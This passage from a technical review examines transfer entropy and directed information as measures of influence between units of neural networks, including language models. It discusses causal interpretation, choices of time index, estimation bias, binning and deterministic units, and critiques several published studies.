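Slow recording is another source of exchange within one time step. Amblard and Michel (2012), in *Causal conditioning and instantaneous coupling in causality graphs*, point out that a recording device averages over a window of time, so any influence faster than that window looks instantaneous. Their example is functional brain imaging, which has a long window for each sample.

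### Adding a third series

A researcher who also records a third unit, Z, can condition on it in two ways, one of which uses only Z's past. The split and the identity above then hold with Z's past added to every condition. But if X and Y both copy Z within the step, the exchange between them is still 1 bit, because Z's past does not contain the value they copied.

The other way is to also condition on Z's present value, which removes that bit but can create dependence between X and Y. For example, if X and Y are independent fair bits and Z is on exactly when they differ, the exchange between X and Y is zero given only Z's past, but 1 bit once Z's present is included.

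Amblard and Michel simulated four series, some pairs of which had correlated noise, in 100 blocks of 3,000 steps. Conditioning on the past alone identified the pairs with correlated noise. Conditioning on the present as well removed one of those links and added one between two series with independent noise, although the estimator often failed to detect the added link.

Including Z's present value also breaks the two-part split. Applying the chain rule several times gives, for each step,

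I(Xⁱ; Yᵢ | Yⁱ⁻¹, Zⁱ) = I(Xⁱ⁻¹; Yᵢ | Yⁱ⁻¹, Zⁱ⁻¹) + I(Xᵢ; Yᵢ | Xⁱ⁻¹, Yⁱ⁻¹, Zⁱ) + Δ

Δ = I(Zᵢ; Yᵢ | Xⁱ⁻¹, Yⁱ⁻¹, Zⁱ⁻¹) − I(Zᵢ; Yᵢ | Yⁱ⁻¹, Zⁱ⁻¹)

The first two terms are conditional transfer entropy and conditional exchange. The remaining term, Δ, is the change in the same-step dependence between Z and Y when we also condition on X's past, and it can be negative. Suppose Z copies X's previous bit and Y copies Z within the same step. Zᵢ determines Yᵢ, so the left side is zero. Z's past does not yet contain the copied bit, so the conditional transfer entropy is 1 bit. The conditional exchange is zero, so Δ is −1 bit.

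In this example, Z relays everything that passes from X to Y, but conditioning on Z's past does not reduce the transfer entropy, because Y copies Z within the same time step. *Directed Information* gives the split for three series without Δ but conditions the transfer term only on Z's past, so its formula would make the total here 1 bit instead of zero.

### When directed information has a causal reading

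Directed information, like transfer entropy, depends only on observed distributions. *Directed Information and Transfer Entropy* questions both as definitions of causality because they seem to ignore confounding, but acknowledges that a result in Raginsky's *Directed Information and Pearl's Causal Calculus* (2011) challenges this view. Raginsky's paper relates directed information to Pearl's interventions.

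Raginsky assumes that the variables have a known causal order, and that each one is a function of earlier variables and a random disturbance independent of all the others. For two series, the order might be x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂ and so on. Suppose that an experimenter sets the whole Y series to chosen values. Each x still follows from the earlier values by its usual rule, so

p(xⁿ | do(yⁿ)) = ∏ p(xᵢ | xⁱ⁻¹, yⁱ⁻¹) = p(xⁿ ‖ yⁿ⁻¹)

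This is the feedback product from the "no influence" factorization. Putting it into the definition of directed information gives

I(Xⁿ → Yⁿ) = average of log₂ [p(xⁿ | yⁿ) / p(xⁿ | do(yⁿ))]

The directed information from X to Y therefore measures how much the distribution of X after observing Y differs from its distribution after setting Y. If Y only copies X, for example, observing Y reveals X, but setting Y has no effect on X and so reveals nothing about it. This difference exists because X influences Y, which is why the measure is directed from X to Y. Under Raginsky's assumptions, a positive value means that X influences Y.

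The result depends heavily on which unit is assumed to come first. In the same-step copy, a researcher who knows that X comes first can leave out Y's present value when measuring from Y to X, and gets 1 bit from X to Y and zero from Y to X. Someone who assumed that Y came first would get the reverse from the same data. In an artificial network the order is usually known, because the program fixes which unit computes first.

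An unrecorded common driver violates the other assumption, that the disturbances are independent. Raginsky extends the definition of directed information to any two groups of variables within a larger system and applies it to two variables that share a cause but do not influence each other. The directed information in each direction equals their mutual information.

Recording the common driver can solve this problem. Let Z be a coin toss, let Y copy Z, and let X copy Z with a 10% chance of error. The probability that Y is on is 0.9 when a researcher observes that X is on, but 0.5 when the researcher switches X on. A researcher who has recorded Z can calculate the second probability without intervening, by averaging the probability that Y is on given X = 1 and each value of Z, weighted by how often Z takes that value: ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = 0.5.

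This is Pearl's back-door adjustment. Raginsky shows that it gives the right answer if the directed information from Y to X, conditional on Z, is zero. X must not influence Z, and Y must not be a direct cause of X. Pearl's original criterion needs only the causal graph, but Raginsky's also needs the probabilities.

*An Information Theoretic Measure of Judea Pearl's Identifiability and Causal Influence* (2013) objects that Raginsky connects directed information to Pearl's calculus only loosely and says little about identifiability, meaning whether the graph and the observed distributions are enough to determine a causal effect. That objection is fair for the back-door result, which covers only one sufficient condition. The criticism does not affect the formula for two series, which follows directly from the known order and the independent disturbances.

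## What plays the part of time in a neural network

Transfer entropy needs an ordered series of values for each unit. Brain recordings are ordered by clock time, but an artificial network has no single clock. It computes layer by layer, sometimes word by word, and on one input after another, while training slowly changes its weights (the numbers that set the strength of its connections). A researcher can treat any of these orders as time, and the choice determines what counts as the target's own past and what a positive transfer entropy means.

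| Time index | Target's own past | Is the series stationary? | Average over | What a positive value means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent steps | Its activations at earlier steps | Yes, with fixed weights, steady input and no start-up steps | Steps, or repeated runs | The source's earlier activity helps predict the target as the network runs |
| Token positions | Its activations earlier in the text | Only roughly | Positions and texts | The source's activity on earlier words helps predict the target's activity on the next |
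| Layer depth | Its state one layer earlier, if it has one | No, each layer has its own weights | Inputs, for a fixed pair of layers | An earlier layer adds to what the target's previous state reveals |
| Training samples | Its activations on earlier samples | Only with fixed weights and a steady mix of samples | Samples | The source's response to one sample helps predict the target's response to another |
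| Epochs (passes through the training data) | Its values after earlier epochs | No, learning changes it | Epochs | The source's earlier progress in training helps predict the target's later progress |

### Recurrent steps

Recurrent networks fit the definition best, because a connection from X to Y carries Xₜ into the computation of Yₜ₊₁. *Neuroevolution on the Edge of Chaos* (2017), whose set-up is typical, used echo state networks, in which the internal weights are random and fixed, so training adjusts only the output. Each network had 151 units, including one that passed the input to all the others. Each network ran for 1,000 steps to remove the effects of its starting state, then for another 2,000 to produce the data. The result was the mean transfer entropy over all connections with a nonzero weight. The experiment repeated work by Joschka Boedecker and colleagues, who had suggested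 that transfer entropy peaks at the border between ordered and chaotic behaviour.

The input is a common driver of all the units in such a network, so a careful analysis also conditions on the input's past.

Many recurrent networks process short sequences, such as sentences, instead of one long one. Activations near the start of a sequence may differ systematically from later ones. To avoid pooling them, a researcher can run the network on thousands of sequences and count across runs at the same step. This gives a separate transfer entropy for each step and does not require stationarity.

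Even in a recurrent network, some influence can occur within a time step. If the network has several layers, an upper layer usually receives the lower layer's value from the same step, and that dependence counts as instantaneous exchange.

### Token positions

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and each unit produces one activation per token. Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026), in *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, recorded the output of attention heads at each token while models wrote 100-token responses to prompts from six task categories. Each output is a list of numbers, but they kept only its length as a vector. This gives one series per head, in which outputs with the same length but different content look identical. They analysed the series with an information decomposition rather than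 transfer entropy, and in a separate test disabled heads to measure their importance. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, point out that the analysis covers only interactions between two heads at a time.

A transformer's design limits which influences can cross from one token to the next. A head in layer 10 can read what the layers below it computed at earlier positions, so lower layers can influence higher ones with a delay. Lower layers can also influence higher ones at the same position, which counts as exchange. A higher layer can influence a lower one at the next position only through the token the model generates, which becomes the next input. If the model is only processing a fixed text, this route does not exist, and any transfer entropy from a higher layer to a lower one must come from something that affects both,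 such as the text itself.

The same limits apply to the target's own past. A head receives its own earlier outputs only indirectly, through the tokens the model has generated. Its past activations help with prediction because they reflect the text so far, not because the head uses them as memory.

Responses are short, which makes transfer entropy hard to estimate. *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026) analyses pairs of heads or layers with a delay of one token and excludes only responses with fewer than five steps. The method assumes Gaussian values and needs the covariance matrix of four quantities: the values of both units before and after each transition. A five-step response has only four transitions, which is too few for a usable estimate of that matrix.

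*Forget BIT, It is All about TOKEN* (2025) applies transfer entropy to tokens. It argues that a transformer already computes the quantity that transfer entropy averages, because it is trained to predict each token from the preceding ones. This prediction gives only one of the two probabilities in the formula, which also requires the probability of the next token without the source's history. Moreover, the result would describe a dependence between texts, not between units of the network.

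### Layer depth

When a network processes one input, its layers compute in a fixed order. *C03 — Transfer Entropy*, a 2026 page on the Mechanistic Validity website, treats this order as time. If X(ℓ) is the source's value in layer ℓ and the target is k layers further on, its formula is

T(X→Y) = H(Y(ℓ+k) | Y(ℓ+k−1)) − H(Y(ℓ+k) | Y(ℓ+k−1), X(ℓ))

The probabilities have to come from many inputs, with the two layers fixed, because different layers have different weights.

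The target's own past is harder to define, because an attention head exists in only one layer. Head 3 of layer 7 is not an earlier state of head 3 of layer 8, since the numbering within a layer is arbitrary. If it were treated as one, renumbering the heads could change the transfer entropy without changing what the network computes.

The residual stream, a running total that each layer reads and adds to, has a state at every layer. If the target is the whole residual stream at all token positions, its state before a layer determines its state after that layer. No source can improve the prediction, so transfer entropy is zero regardless of what the attention heads do.

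Contrary to the page's guide to reading the values, a high value in one direction and a low value in the other do not imply "genuine directed flow", and a zero value between units with high mutual information does not imply a common cause. Suppose a head in layer 2 copies a random bit from the input, and a head in layer 5 copies the same bit directly from the residual stream. If the later head's assumed past does not contain the bit, the transfer entropy from the first head to the second is 1 bit, although disabling the first would not affect the second. Conversely, if the target received a bit from X two layers ago and has kept it since, its previous state already contains the bit, so the transfer entropy from X is zero despite X's influence.

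According to the page, the accompanying script, 07_ocse.py, perturbs one component's activation and measures how the change spreads to later components. This is an intervention rather than an estimate of the formula, and it involves neither the target's past nor a conditional entropy. In the two examples above, it would find no effect in the first and an effect in the second, the opposite of the formula's results.

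*MLP Can Be A Good Transformer Learner* (2024) also uses "transfer entropy" to name an intervention. It replaces a source attention layer with a mapping that leaves its input unchanged, and compares a target layer's entropy before and after. The aim is to find attention layers whose removal would have little effect on the final output.

In the doctoral dissertation *Examining Information Flows Within Transformer Models Using Transfer Entropy* (University of Central Florida), Barham (2025) proposes transfer entropy as a way to explain transformers. Barham takes the approach from neuroscience, uses it to map information flows between components, and defends it against its critics. The meaning of an arrow between two heads on such a map depends on whether time is indexed by token or by layer.

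### Why independent samples give zero

Ordinary feedforward networks, such as image classifiers, have no recurrent steps or token positions. Researchers who apply transfer entropy to them have mostly treated the sequence of samples as time, so step t is the t-th image.

Suppose that the weights are fixed and each input is an independent draw. Both units' activations then depend only on the current input:

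Xₜ = g(inputₜ) and Yₜ = h(inputₜ)

The next input is independent of all earlier ones, and so is the target's response to it. Therefore

p(yₜ₊₁ | yₜ⁽ᵏ⁾, xₜ⁽ˡ⁾) = p(yₜ₊₁) = p(yₜ₊₁ | yₜ⁽ᵏ⁾)

The generalized Markov property holds, so transfer entropy is zero for every k and l. It is zero however strong the connection is, because even an exact copy happens within one time step, like the same-step copy in the previous section. It also stays zero when the network contains noise, as long as the noise is drawn independently for each sample.

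Real training sets come close to this ideal. Programs usually shuffle the set and use each sample once per epoch, so a sample does not appear again until the next epoch. For a set of n samples, this creates a correlation of only −1/(n−1) between successive activations of a unit.

### What can produce nonzero values

Training changes the weights, which can make activations drift, and this drift can look like transfer. Suppose that two unconnected units are each on for 10% of the samples in the first half of a recording and 90% in the second half. Their values are otherwise independent. Transfer entropy is zero within each half, but calculating it over the whole recording gives 0.09 bits in each direction, because the source's last value helps show which half the sample belongs to.

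Training also creates a real influence from one sample to the next. If the program updates the weights after every sample, X's activity on one sample affects the weight between X and Y, and therefore Y's response to the next sample. This influence depends on the learning rate, which scales each update. It comes from the learning process, not from the signal that X sends to Y as the network processes an input.

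The order of the samples can also affect the transfer entropy. Suppose there are two classes of image, and each image has a 90% chance of belonging to the same class as the one before. X detects the class perfectly, and Y detects it with a 10% error rate through a separate pathway. With k = l = 1, the transfer entropy from X to Y is 0.12 bits, although the units are not connected. Shuffling the images reduces it to zero.

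Short series add estimation bias. For binary units with k = l = 1 and a true transfer entropy of zero, the estimate multiplied by 2N ln 2 approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom, where N is the number of steps. The average estimate is therefore about 1.44/N bits, or 0.07 bits for 20 steps and 0.014 bits for 100. Units that are rarely on can have a smaller bias.

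A program may align the series differently from the definition of transfer entropy. It may pair the target's response to each sample with the source's response to the same sample, treating the later layer as one time step later. A strong connection then produces a large value, which measures the dependence between the two units' responses to the same sample.

Freezing the weights and presenting the samples in random order helps to separate these explanations, because it removes the effects of drift, learning and sample order. Any positive value that remains comes from bias or misalignment, and bias shrinks as the series grows.

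### Feedback connections in AlexNet

According to Moldovan, Cataron and Andonie (2021), in *Learning in Feedforward Neural Networks Accelerated by Transfer Entropy*, only two earlier groups had used transfer entropy to improve a network's learning. Obst, Boedecker and Asada used it in 2010 to tune the units of echo state networks. Herzog, Tetzlaff and Wörgötter (2017), in *Transfer entropy-based feedback improves performance in artificial neural networks*, used it to add feedback connections to AlexNet, an eight-layer image classifier.

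Herzog and colleagues trained the network on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small images in ten classes. They then ran it on all the images with fixed weights and recorded a unit as on if its activation exceeded 0.001. For each class, they calculated transfer entropy between units in different layers, setting k = l = 1 and treating two successive images as the two time steps. For non-adjacent layers, they also conditioned on units in between. They averaged the results over the ten classes. Where the average was below a threshold, they added feedback from the later unit to the earlier one. The feedback weights were tiny, but larger between layers that were further apart.

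Accuracy rose from 85.5% to 94.62%, with about 75% more connections. In control experiments, shuffling all the feedback weights reduced accuracy to 18.3%, and shuffling them within each pathway reduced it to 30.2%. Giving every feedback connection the same weight produced an accuracy of at most 87.1%. These results suggest that the placement of the feedback mattered, but they do not show that transfer entropy identified the right places.

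The reported transfer entropies are hard to explain. The mean was 0.8 before the feedback and 0.6 after it, while the maximum for a binary unit is 1 bit. With fixed weights and unrelated images from one class, the true value before the feedback should be close to zero. Drift is impossible, and with 6,000 images per class the bias would be only about 0.0002 bits. The remaining possible explanations are an informative order of images within each class, a different alignment, or an error in the calculation. Repeating the calculation with the images in a new random order would have tested the first explanation.

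In a 2020 follow-up, the same group kept only about 3.5% of the possible feedback connections and adjusted their strengths with a genetic algorithm, which improves a set of candidates by repeatedly varying them and selecting the better ones.

### Transfer entropy in the training rule

Moldovan and colleagues calculated transfer entropy while the weights were still changing. They recorded pairs of units in adjacent layers, made the activations binary with a threshold, and used a history length of 1. The source was the unit in the later layer and the target the unit in the earlier layer, against the direction of the network's connections. They then multiplied each weight update by 1 − te, where te is the calculated value:

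Δw = −η (∂C/∂w) (1 − te)

Here η is the learning rate, and ∂C/∂w is the slope of the error with respect to the weight. The first stage of training produced the te values, and the second used them as fixed multipliers.

The first test was XOR, in which a network must report whether two binary inputs differ. Over ten runs with a limit of 300 epochs, the modified network needed an average of 62 epochs to reach full accuracy and the ordinary one needed 250, counting failed runs as 300. (The paper prints 349.9 for the ordinary network, which is above the limit.) On ten standard datasets, the modified network always needed fewer epochs, and its accuracy was higher on six and lower on four. Accuracy rose most on a dataset of glass types, from 35.8% to 52.5%.

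The te values cannot be transfer entropies. Some reached 6 or −6, whereas transfer entropy to a binary target, computed from consistent counts, is always between 0 and 1 bit. One possible cause is the paper's general formula, which sums over time steps instead of over combinations of values. A program that followed it literally would add a combination's term every time that combination occurred, so the total could be negative or grow with the length of the series. Moldovan and colleagues acknowledge that the negative values do not fit their definition.

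The training rule may still have worked for other reasons. Part of the gain could come from larger steps, since a te of −6 makes an update seven times larger, and a te of 6 reverses it and makes it five times larger. On XOR, the ordinary network also learned faster with a learning rate of about 0.1 than with the 0.025 used in the main comparison. Giving every connection the same te would test this explanation, and the paper lists that control experiment but gives no figures for it.

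Moldovan, Caţaron and Andonie (2024), in *Learning in Convolutional Neural Networks Accelerated by Transfer Entropy*, extended the method to larger image classifiers. To save time, they calculated transfer entropy only between the last two layers, over sliding windows of 90 to 4,000 samples. They multiplied the updated weights by the identity matrix minus the te values, whereas the earlier method multiplied only the updates.

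| Dataset | Target accuracy | Epochs to target, with / without te | Accuracy when the te network reached the target, with / without te | Total training time, with / without te |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 98% | 5 / 6 | 98.02% / 97.58% | 10,550 s / 492 s |
| Fashion-MNIST | 97% | 23 / 28 | 97.0% / 97.02% | 1,720 s / 1,162 s |
| STL-10 | 98% | 5 / 7 | 98.33% / 78.63% | 128 s / 53 s |
| SVHN | 94% | 9 / 11 | 94.05% / 91.67% | 4,587 s / 5,369 s |
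| USPS | 99% | 3 / 3 | 99.32% / 99.05% | 1,138 s / 102 s |

The method needed fewer epochs on four datasets but less training time on only one. The Fashion-MNIST figures are inconsistent, because the ordinary network had already exceeded the 97% target at epoch 23.

The te values spiked at the start of each epoch, which Moldovan and colleagues attribute to the reshuffling of the training set. Shuffling by itself makes successive samples closer to independent, so it should not raise transfer entropy. The gradients also spiked then, so rapid weight changes are a likelier cause. Estimation error could account for much of the remaining variation. For SVHN, the plotted standard deviation of the te values does not exceed about 0.008, where the plot's scale ends. With the 200-sample window used for that dataset, estimation error alone would produce a standard deviation of about 0.007 bits if the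 true transfer entropy were zero.

When the researchers applied the method to the last two layers of a network already trained without it, the results varied between runs. Using a random 10% of the units in those layers still improved accuracy significantly, so the benefit does not seem to depend on finding particular connections.

*Information Plane Analysis Visualization in Deep Learning via Transfer Entropy* (Moldovan, Caţaron and Andonie, 2024) uses transfer entropy to describe training rather than to change it. It starts from the information bottleneck theory that a good network compresses its input while keeping what it needs to predict the output. Transfer entropy between layers fell within each epoch and closely followed the training error, and the paper interprets this fall as compression.

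Bias should cause a similar fall in the smaller networks, where the program recalculated transfer entropy after each sample from a series that grew until it reached the length of the epoch. If the series restarts each epoch, the bias falls from 0.07 bits after 20 samples to 0.007 after 200, even if the network learns nothing. In another test, with a fixed window of 20 samples, average transfer entropy hardly changed over 200 epochs, although the network reached 97% accuracy within the first ten. The larger networks also used series of fixed length, so changing weights could explain the fall there, but growing series cannot.

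*Transfer Entropy in Deep Neural Networks* (Andonie, Caţaron and Moldovan, 2025) surveys this line of work. It reports that longer series give values of only 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁶, too small to be useful in training. Such values would be expected if the samples were independent, because estimation bias alone produces them for series of roughly 14,000 to 1.4 million steps. The survey states that a high transfer entropy does not prove causation, but later says that high values "indicate strong causal relationships".

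The survey also covers networks that classify the nodes of a graph, such as papers linked by citations. The series is a node's list of features, so the position in the list plays the part of time. Such a list often has no natural order. In the Cora citation dataset, for example, each feature records whether a paper contains a certain word, and listing the words in a different order could change the transfer entropy. The method improved average accuracy on six of nine datasets, but the gain was larger than the variation between runs only on Cora, where accuracy rose from 84.3% to 88.0%.

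### Epochs as time

A researcher can also record one value per unit after each pass through the training data. In *Transfer entropy and O-information to detect grokking in tensor network multi-class classification*, Pomarico, Cilli and colleagues (2025) did this with a classifier based on methods from quantum physics, which had a separate component for each of three image classes (dresses, sneakers and bags). They tracked numerical summaries of each component through training and calculated the transfer entropy between components.

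The value from the sneaker component to the dress component was about 1.5 standard deviations higher than the corresponding value in a second task, which used satellite images. Pomarico and colleagues conclude that the sneaker component drives the dress component and call this a "causal hierarchy".

The series does not support that conclusion. Each component had one main transition during training, and the sneaker component's came a few passes before the dress component's. So the recording contains essentially one instance of a sneaker change preceding a dress change, however many values it has. Two classifiers trained separately, one on an easier task than the other, could produce the same pattern.

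## Estimating transfer entropy when units are deterministic

Most artificial units compute a fixed function of their inputs, so a network that receives the same input twice from the same starting state produces the same activations both times. Any randomness must come from varying inputs, from the random choice of each token when a language model writes, or from added noise. In the noisy copy, a 10% error rate limited the transfer entropy to 0.531 bits. Without such errors, the transfer entropy between continuous activations is often infinite or zero.

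### Zero or infinity

Bian and Bollt study a target whose next value is a fixed function of its own current value and the source's, Yₜ₊₁ = F(Xₜ, Yₜ). They prove that, for k = l = 1, transfer entropy is infinite if, with positive probability, the target's current value is compatible with a continuum of next values. Transfer entropy is zero if the target's current value always determines the next one, for instance because F ignores the source.

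The infinity comes from the Kullback-Leibler divergence in the definition of transfer entropy. Given the current values of both units, the target's next value is a single point with probability 1. Given only the target's current value, the next value is spread over a continuum in which each point has probability zero. This second distribution therefore assigns probability zero to the value that occurs, which makes the divergence infinite. Transfer entropy averages this divergence, so it is also infinite when such cases have positive weight.

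Bian and Bollt compare two maps on the numbers between 0 and 1, where "mod 1" keeps only the part after the decimal point:

u + v mod 1 and 100(u + v) mod 1

Here u is the source's current value and v is the target's. If u and v are independent and uniform, transfer entropy is infinite for both maps. The second map seems to let less information through, because someone who knows u and v to within 0.01 knows the first map's result to within 0.02 but knows nothing about the second's. But knowing u and v to within 0.000001 gives the first result to within 0.000002 and the second to within 0.0002, and each further decimal place improves both equally, without limit.

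Under the Gaussian formula, ½ log₂(1 + signal-to-noise ratio), transfer entropy rises gradually toward the same infinity as the noise shrinks, for any nonzero coefficient. If the source has variance 1 and the noise has a standard deviation of one millionth, transfer entropy is 19.9 bits for a coefficient of 1 and 13.3 bits for a coefficient of 0.01. Halving the noise's standard deviation adds about one bit to both. A coefficient of zero gives zero bits at every noise level.

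The theorem applies only to values that vary continuously, so transfer entropy to a binary unit is still at most 1 bit. Transfer entropy between the units of a language model is also finite if the model reads texts of limited length, because it then has finitely many possible inputs and activations. *How Does Information Bottleneck Help Deep Learning?* (2023) describes another exception: mutual information in a deterministic network can be finite even for continuous inputs if the units clip negative values to zero. Bian and Bollt's results imply that this exception is narrow, since a unit that is clipped half the time but otherwise varies continuously still produces an infinite value.

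### Conditioning on the full state

Let Sₜ be everything the network uses to compute the target's next value, so that Yₜ₊₁ = F(Sₜ). Then, for any source history,

p(yₜ₊₁ | sₜ, xₜ⁽ˡ⁾) = p(yₜ₊₁ | sₜ)

because both sides put all the probability on the single value F(sₜ). The ratio inside the logarithm is always 1, and transfer entropy conditional on Sₜ is zero. This holds for a source that helped to produce Sₜ, and even for one that is part of Sₜ. Fresh noise in F makes no difference, as long as it is independent of the past.

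For the map u + v mod 1, conditioning on v alone gives infinity, and conditioning on both u and v gives zero.

The residual stream of a transformer is a full state of this kind. Luxembourg, Tsur and Permuter (2024), in *TREET*, define a transformer block in a way that amounts to

r(ℓ+1) = r(ℓ) + A(r(ℓ)) + M(r(ℓ) + A(r(ℓ)))

where r(ℓ) is the stream at all token positions before layer ℓ, A is the layer's attention heads and M its feed-forward part. Everything on the right is a function of r(ℓ), which is why transfer entropy to the whole stream is always zero. The zero follows from the architecture and would be the same for random weights. A positive value requires a smaller target, such as one neuron or the stream at a single position.

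Something similar can happen when token positions serve as time steps. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) studies the map from a prompt to a model's hidden state, the list of numbers it computes at a position, and concludes that different prompts give different states. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) notes that the proof's conditions hold for the language model GPT-2, and that the last-layer state at position t depends only on the tokens up to t. If that state is the target and k = 1, its current value identifies the text so far, which determines what every unit has done up to that point. The source's history is then a function of the target's, so transfer entropy is zero even when the model picks the next token at random. An estimator would be unlikely to find this zero, because it would have to learn to reconstruct the text from the state.

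A longer target history can have the same effect as a larger target. Suppose the target's next value is u + v mod 1, where u and v are the current values of the source and target, and the source doubles mod 1 at each step. With k = 1, transfer entropy is infinite. With k = 2, the difference between the target's last two values, mod 1, is the source's previous value, and doubling that mod 1 gives its current one. The target's own past then determines its next value, so transfer entropy is zero, although the source still acts on the target at every step.

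### Bins

A finite recording always gives a finite estimate, but the estimate depends on how the researcher treats continuous values. Counting the raw values doesn't work. *Information Bottleneck* (2021) explains that two inputs to a full-precision network almost never produce the same activation, so the measured entropy of a layer is just the logarithm of the number of inputs. For transfer entropy, each target history occurs once and has exactly one successor, so the target's past appears to predict its next value perfectly and the estimate is zero for every source. One solution is to study networks that compute with only a few distinct values, which *Information Bottleneck* recommends for mutual information.

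The usual way out is to sort activations into bins. For the map d·x mod 1, with x uniform and more than d equal bins of width Δ, Bian and Bollt calculate that the binned mutual information between x and the result is

log₂(1/Δ) − log₂ d

With 300 bins this is 7.2 bits for d = 2 and 1.6 bits for d = 100, which matches the intuition that the second map transmits less. To obtain a transfer entropy, Bian and Bollt propose repeating this calculation for each value of the target's past and averaging the results. Halving the bin width adds one bit for either map, so only differences between values at the same bin width are informative about the maps.

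Bian and Bollt conjecture a general version of the formula for maps that never contract distances, but it fails for the map x + 0.5 mod 1. For this map, the formula gives log₂(1/Δ). With any odd number of bins, each source bin straddles two target bins and the actual value is one bit lower, however narrow the bins are.

Binning the target's own past can also create transfer where there is none. Suppose that at each step, Y's next value is twice its current value, mod 1, and X's next value is four times Y's current value, mod 1. Y doesn't depend on X, and its exact current value determines its next one, so the transfer entropy from X to Y is zero. Now record each unit only as above or below 0.5. Y's record looks like a series of coin tosses, so its past doesn't help to predict its next value. But X is always one doubling ahead of Y, so X's current record equals Y's next one. The estimated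 transfer entropy is therefore 1 bit, the maximum for a binary record, even though X has no effect on Y. Studies that reduce activations to on and off, like those on AlexNet and on training with transfer entropy, are open to this error.

Binned values can also change during training when the true value does not. *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues, 2018) re-examined earlier reports that the mutual information between a network's input and its layers falls as the network learns. With 4,096 equally likely inputs and strictly increasing activation functions, the true value is 12 bits throughout training, but the binned value changed in a way that depended on the bin size. Goldfeld and colleagues show that the binned value was measuring clustering, as activations for inputs of the same class moved closer together and fell into the same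 bins. Moldovan and colleagues' interpretation of falling transfer entropy as compression has the same problem, because they used binary activations.

### Added noise

Adding noise also makes transfer entropy finite, but Bian and Bollt object that the result may then reflect only the noise. If uniform noise of width ε is added to the output of d·x mod 1, the mutual information between x and the output is log₂(1/ε) for every d. With ε = 0.01, it is 6.6 bits whether d is 2 or 100.

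Their proof covers maps that keep a uniform distribution uniform, and the objection doesn't apply to every unit. The coefficient does matter in the Gaussian formula, because a larger coefficient spreads the output over a wider range while the noise stays the same. Adding noise to the recorded source as well would restore the difference between d = 2 and d = 100, since the d = 100 map multiplies an error in the source by 100. But the transfer entropy in bits would still depend on the chosen amount of noise.

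Goldfeld and colleagues avoid an arbitrary blur of the recording by adding Gaussian noise to every hidden unit during both training and use. The noise is then part of the network, so the measured information describes the network that runs. On handwritten digits, a network without noise made 50 errors on average. With a noise standard deviation of 0.1 it made 51, with 0.2 it made 86, and with 0.5 it made 2,200. A small amount of noise barely reduces accuracy, but estimation still takes many samples. For one of their plots, the theoretical guarantee required 4 billion samples, but they used 4 million after checking that more did not change the result.

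### Estimators that avoid bins

Nearest-neighbour estimators treat each step as a point whose coordinates are the target's next value and the two histories, and estimate the density of points around it from the distance to its nearest neighbours. Galeano Muñoz, Bounoua and colleagues (2025) report in *TENDE* that such methods perform worse as the number of coordinates grows, which happens with longer histories and with units that output vectors.

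TREET, a neural estimator by Luxembourg and colleagues, estimates transfer entropy as the difference between two Kullback-Leibler divergences from a common reference distribution. The first divergence is for the distribution of the target's next value given the histories of both source and target, and the second is for its distribution given the target's history alone. For each divergence, a transformer learns to give high scores to real next values and low scores to random draws from the reference. The highest achievable value of the training objective equals the divergence.

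TREET's memory has to be long enough to cover the delays in the data. On a simulated channel whose noise depended on a disturbance 100 steps earlier, its estimate of the channel's capacity was off by 26.9% with a memory of 90 steps and by 5.0% with 130. TREET also includes the source's present value in its definition of transfer entropy, so its estimates include instantaneous exchange and are not comparable with Schreiber's measure.

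Luxembourg and colleagues prove that the estimate converges to the true value as data accumulate, assuming stationary series with probability densities. A deterministic target has no density once both histories are known, so the proof does not apply to it. Galeano Muñoz and colleagues say that estimators built on the same kind of bound can need exponentially large data sets. Their method trains a single diffusion model, a network that learns to remove noise from data, both with and without the source's history. It calculates the divergence from the difference between the model's corrections in the two cases. One version cannot return a negative value.

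None of these methods removes the underlying infinity. If the true transfer entropy is infinite, a working estimator's results must keep rising as the recording grows, so any number it returns depends on the amount of data and the settings.

The method can affect which direction looks stronger. Schreiber analysed a recording of a sleeping patient and found more transfer from heart to breath over a wide range of resolutions. Luxembourg and colleagues applied TREET to the data set that recording came from and found more transfer from breath to heart at every history length they tried. The two analyses differ in estimator, history lengths and treatment of the present value, and any of these could explain the disagreement.

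### Positive values for unrelated units

Estimates from counts are never negative, so when the true value is zero, chance can only push them upwards. Barnett and Bossomaier (2012), in *Transfer Entropy as a Log-likelihood Ratio*, derived the general form of the chi-squared distribution already given for binary units. For long series from a target with a possible values and a source with b, it has

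(a − 1) · aᵏ · (bˡ − 1)

degrees of freedom. The average estimate is this number divided by 2N ln 2, where N is the number of steps.

Suppose two unrelated units each have 25 bins, with k = l = 1 and 10,000 steps. There are 24 × 25 × 24 = 14,400 degrees of freedom, and the expected estimate is 1.04 bits. Kirkley simulated this case and found that the estimate levelled off at 20–25% of its maximum of about 4.6 bits, which agrees with the formula. With two bins instead of 25, the expected estimate would be only 0.00014 bits. Narrower bins preserve more detail, but the bias grows roughly with the cube of the number of bins.

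The bias grows exponentially with history length. Two binary units with k = l = 5 have 992 degrees of freedom, which gives a bias of 0.07 bits over the same 10,000 steps. Conditioning on other units increases the bias in the same way. With k = l = 1 and the last values of ten other binary units in the condition, it is 0.15 bits. For still larger conditions the formula is no longer accurate, because most combinations of values never occur in the recording.

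A linear-Gaussian estimate has only l degrees of freedom for a single source unit, according to *Informative and misinformative interactions in a school of fish*, so its bias grows far more slowly. But it misses nonlinear dependence, and Barnett and Bossomaier's result requires noise with positive variance, which an exactly linear deterministic target lacks.

### Surrogates

A surrogate is a copy of the data altered to destroy any dependence of the target on the source's past. The researcher calculates transfer entropy for many surrogates and checks how often the result is at least as large as the value from the real data. The average of the surrogate values also shows the estimator's bias.

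A good surrogate removes the dependence between source and target but preserves everything else. *Inferring Information Flow in Spike-train Data Sets using a Trial-Shuffle Method* (Walker and Newhall, 2018) compares several ways of making surrogates for simulated spiking neurons. One scatters the spikes at random times, another moves each spike slightly, and a third shuffles the intervals between spikes. Walker and Newhall prefer to pair the source from one trial with the target from another, which keeps both series intact. They found evidence that preserving the intervals between spikes matters.

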